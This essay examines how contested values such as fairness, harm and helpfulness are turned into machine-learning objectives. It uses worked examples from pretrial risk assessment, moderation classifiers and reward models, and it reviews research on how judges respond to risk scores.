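# Abstraction traps: turning contested social values into optimization objectives

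## Turning a social value into something a machine can optimize

Engineers who want a machine-learning system to be fair, harmless or helpful usually have to express that value as a number first. The number goes into the system's optimization objective, which is the quantity they build or train the system to maximize or minimize, together with any constraints on it. Stating a value as a formula, score or rule that a machine can compute is called formalization. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that formalizing fairness tends to fail in five ways, which they called abstraction traps. Companies now do much the same with harm and helpfulness when they build chatbots, so the argument applies to more systems than it did in 2019.

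### Counting a model's errors

Many fairness formulas start from counts of right and wrong predictions. A court might use a tool to predict which defendants will fail to appear if a judge releases them before trial. In this example, which uses invented counts, the court released 1,000 defendants regardless of the tool's predictions, so it learned whether each one appeared.

| | Failed to appear | Appeared | Total |
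|---|---|---|---|
| Tool predicted failure | 150 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 250 |
| Tool predicted appearance | 50 (false negatives) | 700 (true negatives) | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means only that the tool predicted a failure to appear, which is a bad outcome. A true positive is a flagged defendant who failed to appear, and a false positive is a flagged defendant who came to court. A false negative is an unflagged defendant who failed to appear, and a true negative is an unflagged defendant who came to court.

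The base rate is the share of the group who failed to appear, 200 of 1,000, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of those who appeared whom the tool wrongly flagged, 100 of 800, or 12.5%. The false negative rate is the share of those who failed to appear whom the tool did not flag, 50 of 200, or 25%. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, 150 of 250, or 60%.

A defendant who intends to come to court cares about the false positive rate, which is the share of people who would appear but are flagged anyway. A judge looking at a flag wants to know the precision, which is the share of flagged people who would fail to appear. When two groups have different base rates, a tool generally cannot equalize all of these rates between them, so some fairness formulas conflict.

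### Fairness as a penalty

A fairness formula can enter training in two places, as Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, explain: as a constraint, or directly in the function that the training process optimizes. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) gives the second version in its general form:

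minimize: expected loss + λ × R

The loss function measures how wrong the model's outputs are. R is a number, zero or greater, that measures how much the model violates the chosen fairness criterion. The weight λ (lambda), also zero or greater, sets how much a violation counts relative to prediction error.

In the invented court, the value of λ can change which tool is chosen. Suppose the 800 defendants who appeared belong to two groups of 400, and that 70 of the 100 false positives fall in one group and 30 in the other. The false positive rates are then 17.5% and 7.5%, a gap of 0.10. The tool made 150 mistakes in 1,000 predictions, an error rate of 0.15. A second tool has a higher error rate, 0.17, but a gap of only 0.02. If λ is zero, only the error rate counts, so the first tool is chosen. If λ is 0.5, the first tool scores 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 and the second scores 0.17 + 0.01 = 0.18, so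 the second is chosen for its lower score. The scores are equal at λ = 0.25. Someone who sets λ at exactly that value has decided, with no dataset to supply the answer, that narrowing the gap by four percentage points is worth ten extra wrong predictions per thousand defendants.

With a constraint, the designer sets a tolerable gap, say 0.05, and asks for the most accurate tool that stays within it, which rules out the first tool. In practice, designers combine the two methods. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) retrained a model with a range of λ values and kept the smallest one that satisfied its fairness constraints. With a constraint, the designer doesn't have to weigh fairness against accuracy directly, but somebody still has to choose the tolerable gap.

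Someone also has to choose R. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes two common candidates. Demographic parity penalizes the difference between two groups' average predicted probabilities, regardless of who truly has the property. Equalized odds adds the gap in the groups' false positive rates to the gap in their true positive rates, so it depends on who truly has the property. In that paper, both penalties use the model's predicted probabilities before a cutoff turns them into yes-or-no decisions, so training minimizes a number that is already slightly removed from the decisions that affect people.

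The method works as engineering. *FADE* (2021) reports experiments in which raising λ cut the gap in false positive rates from 0.10 to about 0.01 and the gap in false negative rates from 0.08 to 0.04. Penalizing the gap in overall prediction rates modestly raised the mean squared error, a measure of prediction loss, from 0.07 to 0.09. Medical researchers have also adopted the method. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) adds penalties for group disparities in true positive rates to an ordinary loss function. Critics of formalization mostly accept that engineers can shrink such a gap, but they doubt that the gap is what people mean by fairness.

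### Harm as a score, helpfulness as a reward

To measure harm, developers often use a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories. OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* describes one that gives content a score between 0 and 1 in each of 13 categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm and violence. In the guide's example, the classifier flags a frame from a war film for violence (0.86) but not for graphic violence (0.38).

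The score measures confidence that the content belongs in the category, not how much damage the content would do, so a war film may score high and do no damage. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. The score becomes part of an objective when a developer uses it as a constraint, such as by blocking everything above 0.8, or trains a chatbot to keep it low.

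These numbers depend on people's decisions. The category definitions classify hateful content about a religion as hate but hateful content about chess players as harassment, because chess players are not a protected group. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists expert annotation among the sources of the training labels, along with real-world data stripped of identifying details and synthetic examples. It measures accuracy with a score that summarizes the trade-off between precision and the share of true cases caught, where 1 is perfect. Scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. OpenAI also acknowledges that the models may be biased in how they treat mentions of demographic groups. To reduce this bias, its staff wrote template sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the blank with either a demographic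 group or a random object, such as a black blanket. They labeled the sentences about groups hateful and those about objects safe. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier version's score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

To make a model helpful, engineers usually ask people to judge its outputs instead of writing a formula for helpfulness. They fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgments, then train the first model to score well on the reward model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can measure directly. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) objects that reward models, preference data and written principles all move the difficulty into the specification, which may itself miss what people wanted.

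People can also want different things from a helpful system. Großmann takes a list of five possible targets from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A student who asks a chatbot for a finished essay has given a clear instruction, but following it may not serve the student's interest in learning to write. Fitting a reward model to quick judgments of essays would favor either the instruction or the interest without anyone having discussed which should take priority. A fairness penalty is at least a written formula that a critic can read and object to.

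### Contested concepts

The philosopher Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, compared two disputes about a picture. If one person says it is painted in oils and another says tempera, they agree on what the words mean and can examine the paint. If they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they may be disagreeing about what counts as one. Gallie held that for certain concepts the second kind of dispute never ends, but is still genuine, because people can support their positions with evidence and argument. His examples include art, democracy, social justice and adherence to a religion.

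He gave five conditions that define such a concept. The concept must praise some achievement. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity. It must also be open to change in ways nobody can predict. People who use the concept must know that others contest their use of it, and have some understanding of the others' criteria. Two further conditions separate a contested concept from a muddled one. All sides must trace their use to a common model or tradition whose authority they accept, and it must be at least plausible that their rivalry helps sustain that tradition.

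Gallie imagines a championship in a game like skittles. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best. There are no referees or points. Gallie remarked that a quantitative system of awards would be difficult, if not impossible, to work, since there is no general principle for weighing speed against direction. An optimization objective is a points system of this kind, so whoever writes one takes a side by choosing the weights.

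Of Gallie's examples, social justice is the closest to fairness in machine learning. He found two rival accounts of it in popular use: one gives people what they have earned, and the other distributes products so that everyone who cooperates can lead a worthwhile life. He did not think either side should give up. He argued that someone who recognizes that a concept is contested will see rival uses of it as having "permanent potential critical value" for their own. A fixed formula loses that benefit unless the people responsible for it give critics a way to have it reconsidered.

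Gallie himself said that the defense fails if the rivalry wrecks the activity the concept is supposed to praise, or if the burden of sustaining the rivalry is too great. Supporters of formalization can use these limits. A court has to decide today whether to release a defendant, and a judge without a formula still weighs the considerations, but in a way nobody else can inspect.

Even small technical tasks can involve contested judgments. Großmann describes an effort to remove gender bias from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The developers removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". The mathematics didn't determine either choice, though most people would probably agree with both.

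### Fairness as a property of the whole system

According to Selbst and colleagues, computer science students usually start by learning abstraction, which means treating a system as a black box defined by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. This works very well for a sorting program, which is correct if it always returns the list in order, no matter who runs it or why.

Researchers on fair machine learning carried the habit over and defined fairness as a property of the box. Selbst and colleagues answer that "Fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems", such as employment and criminal justice, and not of the tools within them. A court uses the tool's prediction when it decides on release, bail or detention, and people judge the court's fairness by those decisions. Selbst and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat a property of the whole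 sociotechnical system as a property of its technical part. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organizations and rules that make it work.

They credit Lucy Suchman, Harry Collins, Phil Agre and Diana Forsythe with making similar criticisms of an earlier wave of AI research. Agre had trained in AI before he became a social scientist. Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions*, a 1985 research report that later became a book, studied people using a machine whose designers had assumed that users act by following plans. She traced the resulting trouble to a habit of substituting plans for actions, and representations of a situation for its actual circumstances. Later work has made similar arguments. Dolata and colleagues analyzed 310 articles and concluded that fairness is inherently social, though they add that a purely social account would also miss how the algorithms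 shape decisions. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a literature review, counts 20 humanities articles that fault AI practitioners for treating sociotechnical problems as technical and formal. Großmann cites the 2019 argument and extends it to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions or values.

Some philosophers think the thesis goes too far. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that predictive models should meet a standard of their own, "predictive justice", separate from the justice of the decisions people make with them, and that engineers are responsible for meeting it. According to the summary in MINT Lab's *'On the Site of Predictive Justice' published in Nous*, a model that performs differently for systematically disadvantaged groups can deserve moral criticism regardless of how people use its predictions. That seems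 right. If the group with the 17.5% false positive rate is disadvantaged, its members have a complaint even before anyone has studied the judges. But a tool with equal rates would not necessarily make the court fair, and most of what Selbst and colleagues recommend rests on that point.

### The five traps and the order of checking them

Selbst and colleagues divide the abstraction error into five traps:

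- The framing trap is failing to model the whole system over which the value is supposed to hold.
- The portability trap is reusing a solution made for one social setting in another where its assumptions fail.
- The formalism trap is taking a formula for the full meaning of a concept that is procedural, contextual and open to dispute.
- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new technology changes the behavior and values of the system it enters.
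- The solutionism trap is overlooking that the best answer to a problem may involve no technology.

The list starts with the technical model and moves outward to its social setting, and the authors suggest that designers check it in reverse. Someone who starts from the technology and keeps widening the model may improve it a good deal, but never gets to ask whether to build it. So the designer first asks whether a technical solution suits the situation at all. The second question is whether the tool will change its surroundings predictably enough that the problem it solves stays the same. The third is whether it can handle the value's full meaning, including disputes over it. The fourth is whether its assumptions match the place where people will use it, and the last is whether the model includes the relevant people as well as the data.

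Selbst and colleagues still see a place for mathematics. They call most individual contributions to the field "excellent on their own terms" and describe their aim as constructive reform. Two of them, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, had earlier helped turn an American employment guideline into one of the formulas that the paper discusses. The group wants formulas designed for the problems of particular groups of people in particular settings, and wants designers to publish the results of all five checks as limitations of the work. If the first check gives a doubtful answer but the law requires a tool, as Pennsylvania's does for risk assessment in sentencing, they advise designers to work through the other four checks anyway.

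## Deciding whether the value should become an objective at all

Selbst and colleagues describe two situations in which a designer should doubt that any model will work, however much of the social setting it includes. One is a political situation in which people dispute the value or their views of it are changing. A model needs a fixed definition, which doesn't change when opinion does. They would have the designer of a pretrial risk score find out, before building it, whether voters elect the local judges, who may then follow political shifts, whether failing to appear in court is mostly a sign of being poor, and whether the area's population is likely to change soon.

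In the other situation, the setting is too complex to model. If this is because researchers lack evidence, an approximation is as likely to do harm as good, so they should study the likely effects before anyone installs the tool, especially where the stakes are high, as in criminal justice. If the outcome depends on things nobody can measure, such as how local politics will change, Selbst and colleagues call for "heavy resistance" to introducing a new technology at all.

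Taken literally, the political condition would rule out almost every objective in this field, because people will always dispute fairness if Gallie was right. Selbst and colleagues say only that a model may fail to capture a value that changes. A narrower reading seems more useful, since people who disagree about justice can still agree on a limited aim, such as jailing fewer defendants who would have come to court anyway, and a metric can serve that aim while the agreement lasts. A city that is split over whether to jail anyone before trial on a minor charge has no such agreement, and adopting a score for choosing whom to jail would settle the dispute in favor of jailing without a vote.

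### Comparing a risk score with its alternatives

In their pretrial example, Selbst and colleagues start with a social goal, reducing the number of people held before trial, and only then consider whether a risk score would help. They want legal and social research on the likely effects in the particular place, and then a comparison of the score with other algorithms, with what judges do now, and with policies that would make a score unnecessary. One such policy is presumptive release, under which courts release defendants charged with nonviolent crimes by default.

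They give no figures for the comparison, so this example uses the invented court from the previous section. Of its 1,000 defendants, 200 would miss court if released. Suppose that judges working without a tool would jail 300 defendants, and that a court using the tool would jail the 250 it flags. Under presumptive release, the judges would jail only 60, all charged with violent crimes.

| | Jailed | Jailed but would have appeared | Released and missed court |
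|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' present practice | 300 | 180 | 80 |
| Risk tool | 250 | 100 | 50 |
| Presumptive release | 60 | 30 | 170 |

The tool does better than the judges on every measure, so a team that looked only at those two rows would build it. Whether the tool is also better than presumptive release depends on what the team counts. Moving from the tool to presumptive release spares 70 people a needless stay in jail but adds 120 missed court dates, so it is an improvement only if a needless jailing is worse than about 1.7 missed dates. Someone who thinks it wrong to jail people for what they might do would count everyone held before trial, including those who would have missed court. Presumptive release holds 190 fewer people than the tool, so by that count it is better if one jailing is worse than about 0.6 of a missed date.

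The tool's row also assumes that judges follow every flag, which real judges don't. All three policies could also be changed. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) points out that many people miss court because they lack transport or mistake the time. A court could send reminders and pay bus fares under any of the three policies, so a fair comparison would add these measures to every row.

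### Algorithmic formalism and algorithmic realism

Ben Green, who trained in applied mathematics and now teaches at the University of Michigan, came to similar doubts through his own technical work. As he told Justin Hendrix in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (2026), he spent the summer after college on a team that helped the city of Memphis decide where to invest in run-down housing. The team built a model to predict which properties needed investment and whether the city should, for example, repair or demolish each one. The team struggled to get data on the condition of every house. Soon after the handover, the web platform stopped working because the city didn't have the technical staff to maintain it. The biggest problem was that Memphis lacked the money to follow the model's recommendations.

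A ranking of houses helps only if it changes which houses get repaired. It might matter a great deal when there is money to repair fifty houses out of several thousand, but even a perfect ranking changes nothing when there is no money for repairs. The Memphis project therefore illustrates a reason to stop that the two conditions from 2019 don't cover, since such a project can fail even though nobody disputes the value of decent housing and the condition of a house isn't especially hard to model. A list of houses might also have helped officials ask for funds, but a team with that aim could have written a report instead of building a platform.

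Sometimes an institution can act on the predictions but uses them for a purpose other than the intended one. In *Ben Green on Algorithmic Realism*, Green (2026) recalls working on an algorithm to help prevent gun violence while police departments across the country were using similar systems to arrest people at risk instead of supporting them.

In *Algorithmic Realism*, Green and Viljoen (2020) attribute failures of this kind to algorithmic formalism, their name for the dominant way of thinking in computer science. Its practitioners regard algorithms, and themselves, as neutral. They judge an algorithm by properties that its mathematics can express, chiefly accuracy and efficiency, and they tend to assume that algorithms suit every problem. Under algorithmic realism, the alternative they propose, designers accept that their work is political and say what social outcome they want. They consider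 laws, institutions and likely users when they evaluate an algorithm, and they decide case by case whether an algorithm is the right kind of intervention.

Green and Viljoen model this change on an earlier one in American law. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court reasoned from a general liberty of contract that a state could not limit employees' working hours. The legal realists objected that this reasoning ignored how people worked, and argued that courts should judge law by its effects. The realists added to the older methods without wholly replacing them, and Green and Viljoen want the same for computer science, noting that nobody can distribute water or predict the weather without formalizing the problem somehow. Green's book, which MIT Press published in October 2026 under the same main title, turns the idea into a working method. He wrote it partly because other data scientists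 told him they accepted his criticisms but didn't know what to do differently.

Green's work with an emergency medical service is an example of this method. The service wanted faster ambulance responses, and the obvious project was an algorithm to optimize dispatch. Green studied the call records and found that ambulances were spending a lot of time on people struggling with homelessness, mental illness or addiction, who needed social services more than acute medical care. The ambulance service created a unit of emergency medical technicians who traveled by bicycle or car and were specially trained to connect people with social services. Guillaud (2026), in *Pour un réalisme algorithmique*, a French review of the book, places the case in Boston and adds that the calls clustered in certain neighborhoods and peaked in the late afternoon and early evening. Green used such patterns to decide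 where and when the unit should work. He still analyzed data, but nobody had to deploy an algorithm or choose an objective for one. A handful of projects from one career show that this is sometimes the better course, but they can't show how often.

### The case for writing the objective down

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) give the fullest general defense of formalization in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. They start by noting that discrimination is illegal but hard to prove, because a person accused of it can lie and may not know their own reasons. In an eye-tracking study they cite, hiring managers spent an average of six seconds on each résumé, with 80% of that time on just six items. In their view, how people weigh such items against each other remains largely a mystery.

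A manager may say that the firm wants "good workers", but the developer of a hiring algorithm has to choose an outcome to predict, the information about applicants that the algorithm may use, and the past workers it will learn from. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police department where some officers make many arrests and others are good at building rapport with the community. If the developer chooses arrests as the outcome, the algorithm will give high rankings to applicants who are likely to make many arrests, and over time the department will fill up with them. A human recruiter with the same preference can have the same effect on the department without writing the preference down.

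Once the choices are on record, an outsider can test them. An auditor can retrain the algorithm on the same data, and if the new version predicts much better than the firm's version, the firm may have tampered with its algorithm. The auditor can also change one detail of an application and see whether the decision changes, which nobody can properly do with a human recruiter.

The chosen outcome is open to the same scrutiny. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a data-entry firm that measures performance by hours at work, although it could measure the amount of data entered. They note that women may log fewer hours because of differences in home life. Suppose, to add some numbers, that ranking applicants by predicted hours would put 35 women among 100 hires, and ranking them by predicted output would put 48. Choosing hours would then mean hiring 13 fewer women, and a court can ask the firm to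 justify that choice. If the firm says it values hours most, its past performance reviews and promotions may contradict that claim.

Kleinberg and colleagues also expect explicit objectives to make tradeoffs visible. Suppose admitting more minority students would lower an elite college's average first-year grades because those students had gone to worse schools. An algorithm can estimate the size of the drop, and the college then has to say how large a drop it would accept. An admissions officer reading applications makes the same tradeoff, but nobody, including the officer, sees its size.

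This defense requires builders to store every component, including the training data, and make it available for examination. Without such rules, the authors warn, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. They call the people who build algorithms, and the choices those people make, the Achilles' heel of all algorithms. They promise less bias than in unstructured human decisions only "conditional on getting objectives and data right". In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) restate more briefly that algorithms as people use them today can increase the risk of discrimination, and that the specificity algorithms require can help to expose it.

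### The New York bail simulation

The best-known evidence that an explicit prediction can beat human discretion comes from bail decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm's predictions with the decisions of New York judges, who have to guess what a defendant will do if released.

The comparison is hard because researchers can observe crimes only by defendants whom a judge released. If the algorithm would have released someone whom the judge jailed, researchers can't tell whether that would have been a mistake. The judge may also have seen something in the courtroom that isn't in the data. To get around these problems, the study relied on the fact that cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

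A small invented case shows why that helps. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them commit crimes. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 15 of them commit crimes. The algorithm then picks ten more people to jail from the 90 whom the lenient judge released, and the researchers know what all 90 did. If six of those ten are among the 18 who committed crimes, 80 people remain released, 12 of whom committed crimes. The algorithm has jailed as many people as the strict judge, with three fewer crimes.

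In one of the study's simulations of a full policy, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or the jailing rate fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the study found that a court could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. The 2019 paper on discrimination adds that African Americans and Hispanics made up nine of every ten jail inmates, so they would benefit most from fewer jailings.

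These are the upper ends of simulated gains, and no court had achieved them with the tool. Both percentages involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so unlike the small example, they depend on estimates of what those people would have done. They also assume that decisions follow the algorithm's ranking. Judges may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts, such as violent crime in particular or racial inequity. The researchers tried to account for such aims and concluded that machine learning is valuable here only if its users are clear about what the decision should achieve.

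Later work supports the view that judges err in ways that better prediction could correct. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports an estimate by Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics. The other judges may also make such mistakes. Work on prediction algorithms has also moved beyond simulation. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), who worked on the bail study, discuss a New York City algorithm that the University of Chicago Crime Lab built with support from a nonprofit, the Criminal Justice Agency.

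### Formal work that needn't become an objective

Abebe and colleagues look for a position between the critics and the builders. They reject the idea that technology can solve injustice by itself, but they describe four ways formal work can help people who want deeper social change, each with its own risk.

One use of measurement is diagnosis. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested several commercial facial analysis systems and found that they performed significantly worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements, and further research and advocacy led some governments to question, limit or ban the use of facial recognition. A measurement can have effects like these even if no one trains a system to optimize it. It can also have no effect, since people may know the full extent of a problem, such as homelessness, and still lack the will to deal with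 it.

When people formalize a goal, they may also discover that they hadn't agreed on one. Abebe and colleagues consider subsidies that protect households from sudden losses of income. Suppose there is money for only one household. Without help, household A has a 90% chance of serious financial trouble and household B has a 50% chance. The subsidy would cut A's risk to 85% or B's to 10%. A planner who wants to minimize the expected number of households in trouble helps B, because that lowers the number from 1.40 to 1.00, while helping A lowers it only to 1.35. A planner who wants to protect the worst-off household helps A, whose risk would otherwise stay at 90%. Both aims are reasonable, and Abebe and colleagues report cases in which the two aims rank households in exactly opposite orders. Designers may choose between them based on what data they have, without asking which aim people want.

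Computer scientists can also use their expertise to argue that a tool won't work. The American immigration agency ICE planned an algorithm to judge whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society". A group of computing scholars told the agency that no computational method could reliably assess such a trait, and ICE later abandoned the plan. This kind of argument can backfire if officials respond by improving the tool. Nabil Hassein made this point about facial recognition, arguing that making it equally accurate for all races is a different project from restricting its use by the police.

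Computing's last role is to draw attention to a social problem. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is about poverty policy, but its stories of welfare algorithms reached people who would not have picked up a book about poverty. Abebe and colleagues call this role computing as synecdoche, because the algorithms stand for poverty policy as a whole. The risk is that readers come away wanting better software rather than better policy.

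### How far the defense reaches

The defense does establish that human discretion has to meet the same tests as a formula, since bias isn't smaller just because nobody has recorded it. In the invented court, the tool would jail 100 people who would have appeared. A critic may reject the tool for that reason, but must also account for the 180 such people the judges jail now.

The number in an objective may not capture the value it stands for. Abebe and colleagues give the clearest example. At a bail hearing, the legally relevant risk is that the defendant will flee the area or violently harm someone before trial, but pretrial tools often predict whether the person will miss any appointment. Even if an auditor confirmed that such a tool was accurate, and equally accurate for every group, it would still exaggerate the danger posed by someone likely to miss an appointment for a reason such as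 a missed bus. By the time they wrote, more than a hundred civil rights organizations had opposed the tools in their current form or raised serious concerns about them. An audit can show what a tool's makers chose to predict, but people still have to argue about whether that was the right choice.

Green and Viljoen quote an argument that algorithms "permit unprecedented clarity" about tradeoffs by putting numbers on society's competing goals, and reply that this clarity covers only the goals inside the model. A risk score can show how much crime a court would have to accept for a given gain in fairness. It can't weigh pretrial detention against due process, or compare using the score with abolishing pretrial detention. The bail simulation has the same limit, since it compares two ways of choosing whom to jail. A defender could reply that someone can add presumptive release as a third option,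 and that doing so takes more formal analysis. That seems right to me as a matter of method, though making tradeoffs explicit doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to add the option.

The defense also fits some objectives better than others. Kleinberg and colleagues say in the 2019 paper that perhaps the most important way to introduce bias by accident is to train an algorithm to predict a human judgment when it should predict a real outcome. A chatbot's reward model predicts a human judgment, namely which answers people would prefer. Part of the defense still holds, because the model's makers can keep the comparisons and the instructions they gave to raters, and an auditor can test the model with altered answers. But while a police department that trains on arrests has named what it wants, a company that trains on preferences may never have decided what the raters should value, and then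 an auditor has no stated aim to hold the company to.

### The questions that can stop a project

Developers working through a checklist can easily overlook the decision about whether to build. In *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems*, a guide on a UNICEF site, Nolan turns each of the five traps into questions for developers. Under solutionism, Nolan asks whether the technology will elevate values that people can quantify and devalue the others. Developers should think about that, but they could answer it at length without considering whether to build the technology at all.

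Five questions, drawn from the arguments above, keep that possibility open:

1. Who will act on the output, and can they? Stop if they lack the money or authority, as Memphis did, or if they are likely to use it against the people it was supposed to help.
2. Would something simpler do as well? Compare the tool with present practice and with at least one policy that needs no score, and use the same counts for all of them. Stop if the simpler policy does as well.
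3. Do the people entitled to decide agree on an aim that a number can express? Stop if they are still disputing the aim itself, because the designer would be settling the dispute for them.
4. Does anyone know enough about the setting to say whether the tool would help? If the evidence is missing but obtainable, pause for a study or a small pilot. Stop if success depends on something that nobody can measure.
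5. Will outsiders be able to examine the objective and the data, and to have them changed? Stop if the builder won't keep the records or open them, since the tool would then be no easier to audit than the people it replaces.

The questions that are easiest to answer come first. A conversation with the city's budget office might have settled whether to pursue the Memphis project before anyone collected data on houses. Most of these answers can change, because a city can find money and voters can settle a dispute. A project that passes may still fail later. Amsterdam shelved a welfare model after a trial, and Selbst and colleagues accept that shelving a tool may be right after an unsuccessful launch. They add that researchers who decide against building a tool can still publish what they learned about the setting for others to use.

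## Deciding which people and institutions the objective has to cover

Suppose a court has worked through those questions and decided to build a risk score. It now has to decide whether fairness should apply to the score itself or to the decisions judges make after seeing it. Training can equalize only the quantities in the objective, and the framing trap is that whatever the designer leaves out can make the results unequal again.

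### Three frames

Selbst and colleagues describe three ways to draw the boundary. In the algorithmic frame, the designer takes the inputs and labels as given and asks how accurately the model predicts the labels, including on new cases. They argue that nobody can define fairness in this frame because the only goal is to match the labels. In the data frame, the designer can question the inputs and labels, for example by asking whether arrests are a good measure of crime, and can add a formula such as the fairness penalties described earlier. Much fair machine learning research stays in this frame. The sociotechnical frame also includes the people and institutions that act on the model's output.

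An invented example shows how results can differ between the data frame and the sociotechnical frame. A tool recommends detaining 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. Judges accept every recommendation to detain, but they overrule 10% of the recommendations to release people in group A and 30% in group B.

| Per 100 defendants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention | 30 | 30 |
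| Tool recommends release | 70 | 70 |
| Judges overrule the release | 7 | 21 |
| Detained in the end | 37 | 51 |

The tool's recommendations achieve parity as guaranteed, but the court detains 14 more people per hundred in group B.

A designer who knew the override rates could try to cancel them out. If the tool recommended detaining only 10 people in group B, judges would overrule 30% of the 90 release recommendations, or 27, and the court would detain 37 people in each group. But the tool would then treat the groups very differently, and a defendant in group A could reasonably object. The correction also works only while the override rates stay the same. If judges began to overrule 10% of release recommendations in both groups, the court would detain 37 people in group A and 19 in group B.

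### What judges do with a risk score

New York City's courts closely resemble the invented example. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool, which estimates how likely people are to return to court, recommended release without bail or supervision for 87% of Black people, 88% of Hispanic people and 85% of white people. In violent felony cases with that recommendation, judges followed it for 26% of Black people, 32% of Hispanic people and 43% of white people.

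Controlling for other differences between the cases cut the gap between Black and white people from 17 percentage points to 9. Goh and colleagues conclude that judges gave too much weight to criminal records and unstable housing, which the tool had already counted. They couldn't tell whether the judges had looked at the tool. Either way, equal recommendations didn't lead to equal decisions, which is what matters for a promise of equal treatment. But the remedy depends on whether judges look at the tool, because a more accurate score won't change the decisions of a judge who never reads it.

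To find out what a score changes, researchers have to compare similar cases with and without it. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report what they believe was the first randomized trial of such a score in real courts, held in Dane County, Wisconsin. They tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risks that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and comes with a recommendation. Court staff gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge released defendants on a signed promise to return, with no payment, 74.8% of the time without the assessment and 74.4% of the time with it. Racial differences in the decisions hardly changed either. There were hints in these preliminary data that the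 assessment made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores.

A larger trial of the same assessment did find a difference. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Triage Score* on 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges released people without cash bail in 23.6% of cases when they had the assessment, compared with 18.3% when they didn't. In cases where the tool recommended release, having the assessment raised the share of decisions that matched the recommendation from about 20% to about 28%. Judges with the assessment still demanded cash in more than seven of every ten of those cases.

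Differences between the two places might explain the results. The judge in Dane County held hearings, often with information from the lawyers, and was already releasing three-quarters of defendants without payment. Utah's judges decided from paper files, with nobody present to argue, and released few people. A designer who knew only the scoring formula, which is the same everywhere, couldn't have predicted either result.

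Effects can also fade. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider each defendant's risk level and recommended no money bail for those at low or moderate risk. The Intercept (2020) describes a study by law professor Megan Stevenson that found the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. The number of people in jail changed less, because some of those released without bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by 4.

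### Predictions and recommendations

Most tools give judges a risk level and advice about what to do with it at the same time. Kentucky's law happened to add the advice when judges could already see each defendant's risk level. The advice contained no new information about the defendant, so it should have made no difference to judges who cared only about the information in the risk level.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tests how recommendations affect bail decisions, using the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 points counted as moderate risk and received a recommendation of no money bail, while those with 14 points counted as high risk and received no such recommendation (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). Albright compared the two sides of the cutoff before and after the law. Some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the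 law made them look, so she also estimated how many had already been using them and adjusted for that. The recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cutoff.

Her explanation is that a recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with whoever wrote it if the defendant goes on to commit a crime. The public can see that kind of mistake, but nobody can see the mistake of jailing someone who would have behaved well. If she is right, the designer has to consider what judges fear as well as what they know. Changing a tool's advice would then change the intervention, even if its predictions, and therefore its measured accuracy, stayed the same.

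Judges may not extend this leniency equally. According to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article on the Kentucky Law Journal's website, an earlier study by Albright found that judges overrode the state's recommendation more often for Black defendants at moderate risk. The invented example has the same pattern, which a designer who tested only the recommendations would miss.

### Errors or other aims

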